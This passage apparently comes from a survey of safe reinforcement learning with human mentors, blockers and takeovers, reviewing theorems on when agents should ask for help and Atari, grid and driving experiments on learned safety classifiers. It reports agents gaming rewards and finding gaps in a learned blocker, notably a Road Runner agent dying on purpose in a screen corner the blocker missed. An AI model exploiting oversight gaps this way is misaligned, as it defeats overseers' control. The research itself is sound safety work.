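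The number of sections must be much larger than the number of queries and much smaller than the number of steps. With a million sections, the risks would be so small that even an agent that was always wrong would survive with probability at least about 0.61. The theorem holds even if the agent knows L and the whole sequence of inputs beforehand, because it still lacks the mentor's answers.

### An algorithm that asks about unfamiliar inputs

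The proof relies on a mentor whose policy becomes more complicated as the run gets longer. If the mentor follows a rule from a class simple enough to learn, the agent can do much better.

One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs for which the rules in the class can produce every possible combination of two actions. The class "brake above some speed" has a VC dimension of 1. For any single speed, some rule in the class brakes and another doesn't, but no rule brakes at 30 and not at 50. If the VC dimension is finite, the result also requires that inputs are not too concentrated in a few places. If an adversary may choose each input exactly, the class must instead have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement. It limits how many mistakes the adversary can force on a learner who is told the right answer after every choice.

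Plaut and colleagues' algorithm has two parts. The first is a standard learner called Hedge, which gives a weight to each candidate rule for the mentor's behaviour. On randomly chosen steps, the agent queries the mentor and lowers the weight of the rules that disagreed with the answer. On the other steps, it picks a rule with probability proportional to its weight and proposes the action that rule gives.

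The second part checks whether the agent has seen the mentor take the proposed action for a similar input. If the nearest such input is further away than a set threshold, the agent asks. For example, if the agent has seen the mentor brake in fog but never speed up in it, it asks before speeding up but not before braking. This check limits how dangerous each of the agent's mistakes can be, while Hedge limits their number.

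For inputs that take n numbers to describe, the main terms of the bounds are

regret: T^(−1/(2n+1))
queries: T^((4n+1)/(4n+2))

The figures below are calculated from these powers of T, leaving out constants and logarithms. They show how the bounds scale and do not predict what a particular agent would do.

In one dimension with a million steps, the agent makes about 100,000 queries. The threshold for a familiar input is 0.0001, and the agent makes about 100 mistakes. If L is 1, each mistake adds at most 0.0001 to the chance of catastrophe, so the regret factor is 0.01. At ten seconds per answer, the mentor would spend about 280 hours answering queries.

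In ten dimensions, the same million steps require about 720,000 queries, and the regret factor is about 0.52. The agent asks on most steps and still has no useful guarantee. Reducing the factor to 0.01 would take 10⁴² steps, because familiar examples have to cover the whole space of inputs. With examples 0.1 apart, covering a line of length 1 takes about ten, and covering a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes about ten billion. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the result is useful for images only if a much shorter description captures what matters for safety.

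### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

Because an agent could avoid most catastrophes by doing nothing, the 2025 paper asks whether it can also earn a high reward in a Markov decision process where some moves are irreversible, the agent is never reset, and the number of states may be infinite. The paper measures regret by comparing the total rewards the mentor and the agent earn when they run separately from the same starting state. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, regret grows with every step.

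The proof uses three reductions, each of which turns a solution to one problem into a solution to a harder one.

- The first starts from a learner that hears the correct action after every step. The new agent queries at random on k of the T steps, on average, and trains the learner only on those. The bound on mistakes grows by a factor of T/k, so an agent that asks on one step in ten may make ten times as many mistakes as the learner would make over those k steps.
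- The second adds the familiarity check, so that each remaining mistake carries only a small risk. The result is an agent that avoids catastrophe.
- The third leaves the algorithm unchanged and proves that an agent with this guarantee also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Its total regret is at most T + 1 times its bound on catastrophe.

In the third step, Plaut and colleagues split the lost reward into what the agent loses by choosing worse actions than the mentor would have chosen in the same states, and what it loses by ending up in worse states. They control the second loss by defining "catastrophe" so broadly that, for any set of states the mentor would probably have reached, failing to reach it can count as one. The agent never sees its payoffs, so it behaves the same way whichever definition we use to judge it, and one run satisfies the bound for all of them. An agent that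 stood still while its mentor moved towards a goal would fail under one of these definitions.

In the earlier example with one dimension, a million steps and L equal to 1, the agent makes about 32,000 random queries, so T/k is about 32. The number of mistakes is also about 32, so with a familiarity threshold of 0.001 the total risk is about 0.03. Multiplying this by a million steps gives a reward regret of about 32,000, when a perfect run could earn up to a million. This agent asks about a third as often as the 2024 one, but its bound on catastrophe is three times as high. In ten dimensions, it makes about 530,000 queries and may lose about half the reward.

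Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first guarantee of its kind for infinitely many states, but they do not consider the algorithm ready for use. It must measure distances perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and no such detector exists. The agent must also see everything relevant about its state and know the class of rules that contains the mentor's policy. Starting from recorded examples could reduce the number of queries considerably, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space by asking.

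The guarantee also compares the agent only with its mentor. The agent learns from the mentor's actions and never uses the reward, so it cannot find out that another action would be better. If the mentor drives safely but always takes a slow route, the agent will too.

### Agents that can surpass their mentor

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy, so an agent with low regret has to do better than a mediocre mentor. The mentor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must have at least a small chance of taking the best action in every state.

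The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the mentor behaves. At regular intervals it picks one at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't yet ruled out. If so, the agent takes the action. Otherwise it lets the mentor decide.

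Suppose a delivery robot doesn't know whether a bridge is sound or rotten. Crossing a sound bridge is the fastest route, but the mentor takes it on only one trip in twenty. The mentor never crosses a rotten bridge. The robot wants to cross, but the bridge might be rotten, so it asks the mentor to make the trip. Once the mentor crosses, the robot can rule out that the bridge is rotten and cross on every later trip, which makes it faster than the mentor. If the mentor hasn't crossed after 100 requests, the bridge is very unlikely to be sound, because the chance of seeing no crossings on 100 trips with a sound bridge is only about 0.6 per cent.

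The dependence on time is much better than in the results for infinitely many states. With a discount factor of 0.999999, which makes the agent plan about a million steps ahead, the leading powers in the bounds give about 32 delegations and a loss of about 3 per cent of the maximum reward. But the bound on the loss also grows with the number of hypotheses raised to the power 1.5. Ten hypotheses multiply the 3 per cent by about 32, to 100 per cent, so the guarantee is informative only for very short lists of hypotheses or much longer horizons. The sets of states and actions must also be finite, and the designer must tune the algorithm to a particular discount factor.

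Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, allow for environments that never repeat a state and for infinitely many possible models of the world. Their agent gives each model a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule. It then takes just enough of the most probable models to cover a set share of the probability, such as 95 per cent, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result among them.

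An invented example shows how pessimism differs from maximising expected reward. An agent has three models, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A familiar plan earns 0.7 under all three, and a new plan earns 1, 0.05 and 1 respectively. The new plan has an expected reward of 0.715, so an agent that maximises expected reward tries it. A pessimistic agent that covers 85 per cent of the probability considers only the first two models, since their probabilities add up to 0.9. Under those models, the new plan earns 0.05 at worst and the familiar plan earns 0.7, so the pessimistic agent stays with the familiar plan.

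Such an agent would never explore, so it needs a mentor to show it better options. At each step it samples one model of the world and one of the mentor, and calculates the reward the mentor would get if both were right. It defers to the mentor if this exceeds the worst-case reward from its own plan by more than a random margin. If its familiar plan has a worst-case reward of 0.7, the sampled mentor would get 0.9, and the margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2, the agent has a 10 per cent chance of deferring.

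Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's policy eventually becomes at least as valuable as the mentor's, while the probability that the agent defers to the mentor falls to zero. Their Probably Respecting Precedent theorem states that, for any event in a chosen class that has never happened before, the designer can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with high probability, it will never be the first to cause that event. Nobody has to describe the event in advance, and the mentor only has to avoid causing it.

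As the 2025 paper notes, the performance result compares the agent with the mentor starting from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has already made an irreversible mistake can still meet the standard. Protection against such mistakes therefore has to come from the separate safety theorem. Exact calculation is also intractable for the broad sets of models that make the theorem most useful, and the proof gives no rate at which the agent catches up with its mentor.

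### The Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, by Ebtekar and Cohen, replaces the worst-case calculation with a simpler method. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior, its starting set of probabilities, also allows for a large negative reward, −L, that never occurs. After a long run of good rewards, the agent expects them to continue, so it sees little to gain from trying anything new and risking −L.

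The agent usually takes the action with the highest expected value. If even the best available value is −1 or lower, a mentor acts for that step. Suppose the agent gives probability p to a loss of −L on every step from now on. Its expected value is then at most

(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−L) = 1 − (L + 1)p

With L set to 999, the agent hands over as soon as p reaches 0.2 per cent.

It also hands over control at random times to learn from what the mentors do. At each step t that it controls, it starts a mentor period with probability t^(−1/3). A randomly chosen mentor then acts for a number of steps that slowly increases over time. The share of time under mentor control tends to zero, but slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, at the millionth step the agent starts a mentor period about once in every hundred steps it controls, and each period lasts about 230 steps, so mentors are still in control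 about 70 per cent of the time. At the trillionth step, they are in control about 4 per cent of the time.

The capability theorem compares the agent with its best mentor, excluding mentors it almost never selects. On all but roughly T^(2/3) of the first T steps, the agent's expected future reward is close to that mentor's or higher. Ignoring constants and lower-order factors, that allows about 10,000 exceptions in a million steps. Unlike Cohen and Hutter, Ebtekar and Cohen therefore show how fast the agent catches up, and they allow several mentors. But they also make the comparison from the situation the agent has already reached.

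The safety theorem concerns events that a computer program can recognise in the record of what has happened. If the shortest such program is K bits long and

L ≥ 2^(K + C)

for a fixed constant C, the agent's own policy will never be the first to trigger the event. Only a mentor can do that. The theorem works because the prior includes every computable world. One of these behaves exactly like the real world until the event happens and then pays −L forever. No past experience can rule it out, and a simple event needs only a short program, which the prior makes fairly probable. An action that would trigger the event therefore has a low expected value, and the agent avoids it.

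Each extra bit in the event's description doubles the required L. For a 50-bit event, L must exceed 10¹⁵ even before we include the constant. A larger L also makes the agent hand over more readily. The expected number of safety handovers is finite, but its upper bound grows in proportion to L. With L at 999, a discount factor of 0.99 and a world that takes 100 bits to describe, the bound is about 7 million steps. The protection also weakens if a mentor causes the event several times, because the theorem then requires a larger L to keep the agent from causing it.

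Nobody can run this agent as defined, because no computer can calculate its prior. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks could approximate it, but they report no experiments. The safety result also requires every mentor to act safely, including in situations that the agent or another mentor has created. The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. It may earn more reward than its mentors by doing familiar things better, but it will avoid a simple outcome that no mentor has ever produced, even a cure for a disease.

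The four approaches differ most in what they require of the mentor and in whether the agent can do better.

| Agent | Required of the mentor | Can the agent surpass the mentor? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | A learnable policy, with similar answers in similar situations | No, it learns only from the mentor's actions | Queries rise steeply with the number of dimensions |
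| Kosoy | Always safe, sometimes optimal | Yes, it approaches the best policy | Short list of hypotheses, finite states |
| Cohen and Hutter | A policy among those the agent considers possible; safe, if the agent is to be safe | Possibly, and it eventually at least matches the mentor | Intractable calculation |
| *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* | Safe in every situation they inherit | Possibly, but not through simple unprecedented events | Incomputable prior |

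### When the person sees something the agent cannot

All these agents are meant to need their mentor less over time, which makes sense if the mentor's advantage is knowledge the agent can acquire. *Can Humans Be out of the Loop?* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) studies a case where the mentor perceives things the agent cannot, so the agent still needs the mentor after learning everything it can.

In their simulated example, a physician decides at each visit whether to give a patient a drug. The best choice depends on the patient's corticosteroid level, mood and wealth. The physician sees all three, but for privacy reasons the agent sees only the corticosteroid level. The agent does know exactly how the drug works.

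In this example, when the corticosteroid level is low, the physician's choice leaves the patient healthy 25 per cent of the time, on average. An agent that ignores the physician achieves 55 per cent whether or not it gives the drug, because each choice is right for half of the patients and the agent can't tell which half. Because the physician's mistakes are consistent, the treatment the physician rejects succeeds 85 per cent of the time. The best policy is therefore to ask the physician and do the opposite.

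Over the long run, the agent that uses the physician's choice as information earns a total reward of 19,650. The agent that ignores that choice earns 12,162, almost the same as choosing at random, and the physician alone earns 4,649. The physician's choice is useful because it depends on the patient's mood and wealth, which the agent can't observe.

Zhang and Bareinboim prove that the best policy that uses the person's intended action is never worse than the best policy that ignores it. The two are equally good if the person's decision depends only on what the agent can also see. A person's accuracy is therefore a poor test of whether to keep them involved. For example, a skilled operator who looks at the same screen as a fully trained agent may add nothing, while a less skilled one who can hear the machine may add a great deal.

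The benefit also depends on continuing to ask. When Zhang and Bareinboim limited how often the agent could use the physician's choice, the total reward fell roughly in proportion. Access 10 per cent of the time gave about 11 per cent of the possible improvement, 50 per cent gave 46 per cent, and 90 per cent gave 88 per cent. In this example the patient's mood and wealth change independently from one visit to the next, so an old answer gives no information about the next patient, and an agent that stopped asking would lose the whole benefit. An agent might need far fewer queries when the hidden facts change slowly or not at all, as with a permanent allergy.

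The example is extreme because the physician's choice is always wrong on average and the agent knows the outcome of every alternative. A physician who made mistakes at random would give a weaker signal, and an agent without a complete model would first have to learn how to interpret the advice. In a second simulation, the agent learned to do this and earned an average reward of about 79, compared with 50 for an agent that ignored the physician. It took 25 episodes to settle on a policy, or 2 when it started with 5,000 records of the physician's earlier decisions and their results.

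*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives a regret bound for a related learner that pays for expert answers and learns how to correct them. The bound is the sum of three terms: the uncertainty about the risk of acting without an answer, the uncertainty about the risk after buying one, and the loss from learning how to respond. The second term depends on the number of answers bought, not on the total number of rounds.

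Learning to correct an expert can be unsafe. To find out whether the physician's choice is wrong, the agent has to hear it and then sometimes do something else, so the physician must give up the final say that an overseer who can block actions keeps. If the physician is right, each of these trials gives a patient the wrong treatment.

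## Experiments in games: a person blocks, then a classifier takes over

A person who can block an agent's actions has final control over them but has to watch every one. Deep reinforcement learning, in which the agent's policy is a neural network, often takes tens of millions of actions, far more than anyone can watch. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders and colleagues therefore had a person block actions for about 4.5 hours and then trained a classifier to take over. Several later studies copy this scheme or compare their methods with it.

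### How the scheme works

Training begins with a new agent and a game that runs slowly enough for a person to react. At every step, the overseer sees the current screen and the agent's proposed action, and blocks the action if it would be catastrophic. Each block replaces the agent's reward with a penalty. Two of the researchers acted as overseers, and the software stored every screen and proposed action with a label for whether they had blocked it.

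The researchers then pause the game and train the blocker, a convolutional neural network (a type suited to images), on these records. For each screen and action, the blocker outputs a number between 0 and 1, and it blocks the action if the number exceeds a chosen threshold. In Pong and Road Runner, the blocker received colour images of 105 by 80 pixels, while the agent received grey ones of 42 by 42, so the blocker could detect details that the agent could not.

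In the last stage, the blocker replaces the person and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. The blocker learns nothing more during this time, and it stays on for the rest of training.

A blocker also needs a replacement for each action it stops. In the full scheme, it would learn replacements from the person too, but Saunders and colleagues used simpler rules. In Pong, the replacement was always "up". In Space Invaders, it was the agent's own action without the shot. In Road Runner, the agent received the penalty and had to choose again until the blocker allowed an action. The blocker never stopped the action with the lowest catastrophe score, so that the agent could always act, even if every option was dangerous.

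### Results in three games

Nothing that happens in an Atari game is a real catastrophe, so the researchers declared one outcome in each game unacceptable.

| Game | Declared catastrophe | Without oversight | With the learned blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes close to the bottom of the screen | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots their own defensive barriers | More than 10,000 catastrophes | None |
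| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | 0.005 deaths per frame | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

The Road Runner result is a 50-fold reduction, but it still means about 2,000 deaths in 20 million frames.

Saunders and colleagues also trained a comparison agent to test whether penalties would be enough. At first a person blocked its catastrophic actions, as in the main scheme, but afterward the agent was only penalized for each catastrophe. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most the agent could earn in an episode, so no reward could make up for a catastrophe. Space Invaders was a weaker test because the learning software reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so a penalty could not outweigh all the other rewards. In all three games, this agent caused far fewer catastrophes than the agent without oversight, but its catastrophe rate did not appear to be approaching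 zero.

Saunders and colleagues found no sign that blocking made the games harder to learn, even though the agent's actions often had no effect. The blocked agent improved faster than the comparison agent and earned much more reward. Part of that gap may come from the penalties. In Road Runner, for example, the comparison agent sometimes got stuck with a policy that killed it quickly, which brought large negative rewards. The researchers kept the blocker on throughout, so the scores measure how well the agent plays with the blocker present.

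### Why the agent forgets its penalties

The blocked agent's proposals help explain why penalties alone fail. With the blocker switched off, each catastrophic action it proposed would have been carried out. In Pong, the agent kept proposing such actions about once every 100,000 frames, or once every 100 episodes.

There were two likely causes. The agent's learning algorithm, A3C, draws each action at random according to the probabilities in its policy, so it will sometimes draw a bad one. Or the agent might have lost what it had learned about the forbidden zone. To find out which was responsible, Saunders and colleagues turned off the randomness and the learning, first separately and then together.

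| How the agent chooses its action | Still learning? | Catastrophic proposals per 100 episodes (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by its probabilities | Yes | 1.2 (0.4) |
| Always the most probable action | Yes | 7.9 (1.7) |
| At random, by its probabilities | No | 0.3 (0.1) |
| Always the most probable action | No | 0 (0) |

Removing the randomness made things worse while the agent was still learning. Turning off the learning cut the rate to a quarter, and turning off both cut it to zero. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the main cause is catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a neural network to lose old knowledge as it trains on new examples. ("Catastrophic" here describes the loss of memory, not the harm.)

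Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience contains no more penalties for entering it, so the agent begins to forget them. Training continues to adjust the network for other purposes, and the probability of the forbidden move drifts until the agent tries it again. In an ordinary A3C agent that had already mastered Pong, this probability varied between one in a billion and three in ten.

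According to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025), agents trained this way gradually learn to avoid actions the person would have blocked. The Pong figures show that agents can also unlearn this, so the blocker has to stay on as long as the agent is learning. After training, a developer could freeze the agent and have it always take its most probable action. This produced no catastrophic proposals in Pong, though it was tested over only a limited number of episodes.

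One partial remedy for forgetting is to keep reminding the agent. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) stored dangerous and safe experiences separately, so that the dangerous ones would not get lost among the rest. They reran the 2017 scheme on simulated robots and credit this change for much of the improvement. Their agent without supervision kept causing catastrophes even after its performance levelled off. In the grid games of *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent without a blocker likewise reached a reasonable reward but broke the safety rules throughout training. That experiment did not test whether forgetting was the cause.

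### Other agents, and an agent that found a gap

The blocker sits between the agent and the game, so researchers can reuse it with a different agent. Saunders and colleagues tried the Pong blocker on A3C agents with other network designs, on Double DQN (a form of deep Q-learning), and on an agent that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game. A team comparing ten agents would therefore need humans to label data only once. But Pong is an easy case for reuse, because the danger depends only on the height of the paddle, and the paddle looks the same whichever agent moves it.

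Road Runner was much harder. The player controls a bird chased by a coyote, and the bird can survive Level 1 by running away. But dying at the right moment sends the bird back to repeat part of Level 1, where an agent that has not yet mastered Level 2 can earn more points. Agents often learn to exploit this by dying on purpose.

The first Road Runner blocker stopped the usual version of the trick, and deaths were rare early in training. After 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level of the agent without oversight. Videos showed that the agent had started to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner, where it waited for the coyote. The Road Runner looks different there from anywhere else on the screen, and the blocker presumably failed to detect the danger. The agent was penalised only when it was blocked, so each of these deaths earned it extra points without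 a penalty.

The researchers then checked the 20,000 frames they had used to train the blocker and spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels. The retrained blocker cut the average death rate from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, but the researchers found the problem only after the agent had died thousands of times. In preliminary experiments, the agent had found different gaps in an even earlier blocker.

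### Missed harms and needless blocks

With a low threshold, the blocker stops anything slightly suspicious, which prevents more harm but also blocks many safe actions. Saunders and colleagues recommend starting very low and raising the threshold until the agent can learn the task. This produces roughly the most cautious blocker that still allows learning.

Even a small miss rate matters in a long run. At one catastrophic attempt per 100,000 frames, a run of 10 million frames contains 100 attempts. A blocker that misses 1 per cent of them lets one through on average, and the chance of a run without harm is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the miss rate would have to fall to about 0.05 per cent.

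Needless blocks are far more common, because nearly all actions are safe. If the same blocker wrongly stops 1 per cent of safe actions, it stops about 100,000 of them in 10 million frames, or roughly 1,000 for every catastrophe it prevents. This may do little harm if the blocks are spread evenly, since an agent that loses one paddle move in a hundred can still play, but if they all fall on one useful manoeuvre, the agent can never carry it out.

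It is also hard to show that a blocker is good enough. The Pong blocker learned from 120 labelled catastrophes. If a blocker caught all of another 120 in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To confirm a miss rate no higher than 0.05 per cent, the testers would need about 6,000 catastrophes without a miss.

These estimates assume that the agent's attempts resemble the test examples, which stops being true if the agent learns from the blocker's misses. Imagine a game with 1,000 ways to die, of which the blocker misses ten. While the agent tries them at random, one attempt in 100 gets past the blocker. Then the agent finds one of the ten, earns extra points without a penalty, and does it again. If it repeats this death once every 1,000 frames, a run of 10 million frames will contain about 10,000 harms instead of one. The blocker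 still recognises 99 per cent of the ways to die, but almost all of the agent's attempts now use one that it misses.

Testing the classifier on held-out records does not reveal this, because the records come from an earlier, less skilful agent. Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the person back for further periods of oversight as the agent's behaviour changes. The risk also depends on the reward. Entering the forbidden zone in Pong earned the agent nothing, so it had no reason to keep using a gap even if it found one.

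### What the human work costs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time with a simple formula:

human time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophic one × catastrophic examples needed

For Pong, this gives 0.8 × 166 × 120 = 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours. The middle number, 166, was small because the new agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames the agent had learned to avoid it, and the number rose to about 100,000. If the agent had behaved this well from the start, the same 120 examples would have taken 0.8 × 100,000 × 120 = 9.6 million seconds. This is the basis for Saunders and colleagues' figure of 110 days, which assumes continuous work and would be most of a year at eight hours a day.

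A blocker therefore takes longer to train and test when the agent is more careful. Collecting the 6,000 test catastrophes from the example above would take about 220 hours at Pong's early rate and about 15 years at the later rate.

Dangers that appear late in a task also take a lot of human time to guard against. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that a person would need at least a year to oversee that many frames, and they conclude that their version of the scheme would not scale to such games.

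Where the scheme does work, it saves a lot of labour. In a shorter version published in 2018, Saunders and colleagues report that labelling about 40,000 frames of Space Invaders took 4 hours, and that supervising all 5 million frames of training would have taken 125 hours. Scaling up the 4 hours in proportion gives 500 hours, perhaps because the agent chose an action only on every fourth frame. By either estimate, the blocker took over more than 95 per cent of the work.

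The researchers could also save time by putting the agent in danger more often. In Space Invaders, the agent learned from its first penalties to stay to the left of the left-hand barrier, so it never went under the other two. Collecting examples of shots at those barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so the researchers started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right. Xu and colleagues started some episodes near an obstacle and withheld the penalty for hitting it, so that the agent did not learn to stay away too soon. Their overseers needed only about 0.1 seconds per label and finished in 3 to 5 hours. These extra attempts are harmless in a simulator, but an overseer would have to stop every one of them on a real machine.

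Another proposed way to save the overseer's time is to let them rest while the agent is far from danger and call them back when the agent reaches unfamiliar situations. But the software that decides when to call them back must never miss a new kind of catastrophe, so it needs the same reliability that was hard to achieve in the blocker.

### A hybrid with a learned model of the environment

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) reduced the time a person spends supervising by changing how the agent behaves during that time. They first trained a neural network on 50 episodes of random moves to predict the next state and reward. For the next 150 episodes, a planner generated random sequences of actions, used the network to predict each sequence's reward, and carried out the first action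 of the best one. They then used the planner's successful runs to give a model-free agent a starting policy, and trained that agent for another 1,000 episodes. The person blocked actions only during the first 25 episodes, for up to 1,000 steps, before a learned blocker took over.

They compared this with a blocker trained on data from a model-free agent. The task was Island Navigation, a small grid in which the agent must not enter the water. The table's percentages of safe actions blocked are approximate, calculated from the accuracy, precision and recall that Prakash and colleagues report.

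| Steps a person supervised | Hybrid: dangerous actions blocked | Hybrid: safe actions blocked | Model-free: dangerous actions blocked | Model-free: safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 44% | 98% | 81% |
| 750 | 92% | 22% | 100% | 88% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 21% | 96% | 39% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 28% |

After 500 steps, the model-free blocker caught nearly every dangerous action, but it also stopped four out of five safe ones. The hybrid blocker made fewer needless blocks after 1,000 steps than the model-free one after 2,000, so on this task it needed at most about half as much human time. Prakash and colleagues attribute the advantage to the wider variety of situations in the hybrid's data.

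They also counted catastrophes during training in Island Navigation and in a four-by-four grid with fire in some cells. They trained all the blockers in this comparison on 1,000 supervised steps.

| Agent | Catastrophes, grid with fire | Catastrophes, Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Model-free | 162 | 188 |
| Model-free with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid with blocker | 7 | 22 |

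In Island Navigation, the blocker alone cut the model-free agent's catastrophes by only a sixth. Combining it with the hybrid agent worked much better, partly because the hybrid learned a good policy sooner and so proposed fewer dangerous actions. With or without the blocker, the hybrid reached the maximum reward in both tasks, which the model-free agents never did.

The hybrid's blocker had caught every dangerous action in its test, yet the agent still entered the water 22 times. Prakash and colleagues explain that a blocker is likely to fail in states the agent had not visited while the person was watching. Their environments are also very small. The grid with fire has 16 cells and four moves, so a person could check all 64 combinations of cell and move by hand.

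### Which weaknesses remain

The 2017 experiments used only dangers that an agent can avoid at the last moment. Xu and colleagues tested the scheme on dangers that an agent must act earlier to avoid. In one task, a puck has to reach a target without entering a black area. The 2017 scheme prevented catastrophes when the puck could stop within a single step, but the blocker acted too late when the puck needed about 13 steps to stop from full speed. The scheme also did not reliably protect a simulated arm and a four-legged robot. Xu and colleagues' method, which checks an imagined continuation before each action, almost eliminated catastrophes in both versions of the puck task.

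Timing is still difficult for newer monitors. *StepSafe* (2026) trains one to stop language-model agents before they do something irreversible. More detailed training feedback raised the share of unsafe runs stopped exactly at the harmful step from 26.9 to 29.7 per cent, and reduced the share stopped two or more actions early from 22.8 to 19.5 per cent. Stopping early may interrupt harmless work.

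Blockers also still miss dangers that are absent from their training data. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give the example of a simulated car that must avoid two areas, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the car would drive into that area, the filter's learned model predicts that it will jump to a safe place, so the filter rates the drive as safe. To prevent this, they treat a prediction as dangerous when the model is too uncertain about it.

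This again requires a threshold, which Seo and colleagues set using familiar examples. Their method guarantees that the filter will accept a chosen share of familiar situations, such as 95 per cent, which limits false alarms. It gives no similar guarantee about unfamiliar dangers, because nobody has examples of those to test with.

*The Oversight Game* (2025) reports much better results from simulated tool-use tasks in which an agent and an overseer learned together. The overseer stepped in at at least 98 per cent of risky states, and at safe states the agent asked for unnecessary oversight 0 to 19.3 per cent of the time. These figures come from ten successful training runs. A 2 per cent miss rate would still let through two harms in 100 attempts.

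The largest measured improvement has been the reduction in human work. On five real robot tasks in *UniIntervene++*, a learned system cut the rate of human intervention to 0.77 per cent, compared with 54.03 per cent for HIL-SERL, a method that relies on human takeovers. The average success rate also rose, from 83.67 to 89.67 per cent. But these figures measure completed tasks and don't count harmful contacts. The earlier *UniIntervene* describes slow, unproductive exploration as a bigger problem in this kind of training than catastrophic failure.

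That difference in purpose also affects what a classifier can learn from people. *Q-OIL* tested how well simple rules could predict when a person would step in. The best rule, which flagged a robot that had stopped making progress, predicted 61 per cent of the interventions, but only 17.5 per cent of its alarms matched one. A rule based on how poor the robot's current action was predicted 45 per cent, and 11 per cent of its alarms matched. A neural network might predict better than either rule, but if trained on these records it would mostly learn to recognise a stuck robot. The overseers in the 2017 experiments blocked only catastrophes, which made their labels much more useful for safety.

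*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that blocking during training need not limit the agent's final performance, provided the same safety filter stays on afterwards. Agents in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which also keep their filter after training, learn strategies that avoid unnecessary corrections from it. These agents still depend on the filter being right. *FAITH* (2026) acknowledges that its learned filter only approximates the ideal one, so its formal guarantee does not cover the controller it would deploy.

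A blocker that never changes also cannot close a gap the agent has found, as in Road Runner. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates its blocker during training, by default once every 1,000 episodes, using a new estimate of how the environment behaves. An agent that found a gap just after an update could still exploit it for almost 1,000 episodes.

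## Experiments in simulators: people take control and the agent learns from it

A takeover can prevent the same harm as a block, and it also shows the agent what to do instead. Li and colleagues add that takeovers are more practical than blocking schemes that end the run when danger appears, because a moving car can't be instantly returned to its starting point and someone has to drive it to safety.

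Researchers have tested takeovers mostly in driving simulators and on simulated robots, where a crash hurts nobody. In many of these tests, a trained policy takes control in place of a person. This makes an experiment easy to repeat, but it leaves out the effects of human fatigue and distraction unless the researchers simulate them.

### From copying a driver to taking the wheel

The simplest way to learn from a person is behaviour cloning, which trains the agent to copy recorded human actions. Training is safe because the agent doesn't act until it is over. But if a trained driving agent makes a steering error on one step in 100, it has about a 37 per cent chance of driving 100 steps without an error. An error can put the car in a position the person never got into, and the recordings contain no example of how to recover from there, so more errors follow.

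In DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", the agent drives with its current policy, and an expert supplies the correct action for the states it visited. The software adds these answers to the training data, retrains the agent and repeats the cycle. *Towards Physically Safe Reinforcement Learning under Supervision* (Zhang, Balkcom and Li, 2019) points out that an agent trained this way cannot become better than its expert.

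Collecting this data can be dangerous because the agent controls the car while the expert only records what it should do. If the agent steers towards a barrier, the expert may record that it should have steered away, but the car still hits the barrier. Some versions switch control between expert and agent at random, which protects the car only when the expert happens to be driving.

In HG-DAgger (for "human-gated"), the person watches and decides when to take over. They take control when the agent does something unacceptable, drive to a safe state and hand control back. The agent then learns to copy what the person did while in control, but HG-DAgger makes no use of the decision to step in. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) argues that an agent trained this way may learn to correct its mistakes instead of avoiding them. For example,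 a car might learn to swerve back from the edge of the road without learning to stay away from it.

### Three methods for driving

Three later methods, from overlapping teams, also learn from the agent's mistakes. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, use a trained expert policy as the instructor. In their method, EGPO, the agent proposes an action and the software calculates how likely the expert would be to choose it. If that probability is at least a threshold η, the car carries out the agent's action, and otherwise the expert drives.

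The agent learns partly from an ordinary task reward. When the expert takes over, the software also raises the estimated value of the expert's actions and lowers that of the agent's own choices. To keep the agent from relying on rescues, the designers set a limit on interventions per episode and penalise the agent for exceeding it. The penalty grows while the agent is over the limit and shrinks once it is under. Simple adjustments to the penalty tended to overshoot, so the designers used a PID controller, a standard engineering tool that also responds to how long the excess has lasted and how fast it is changing.

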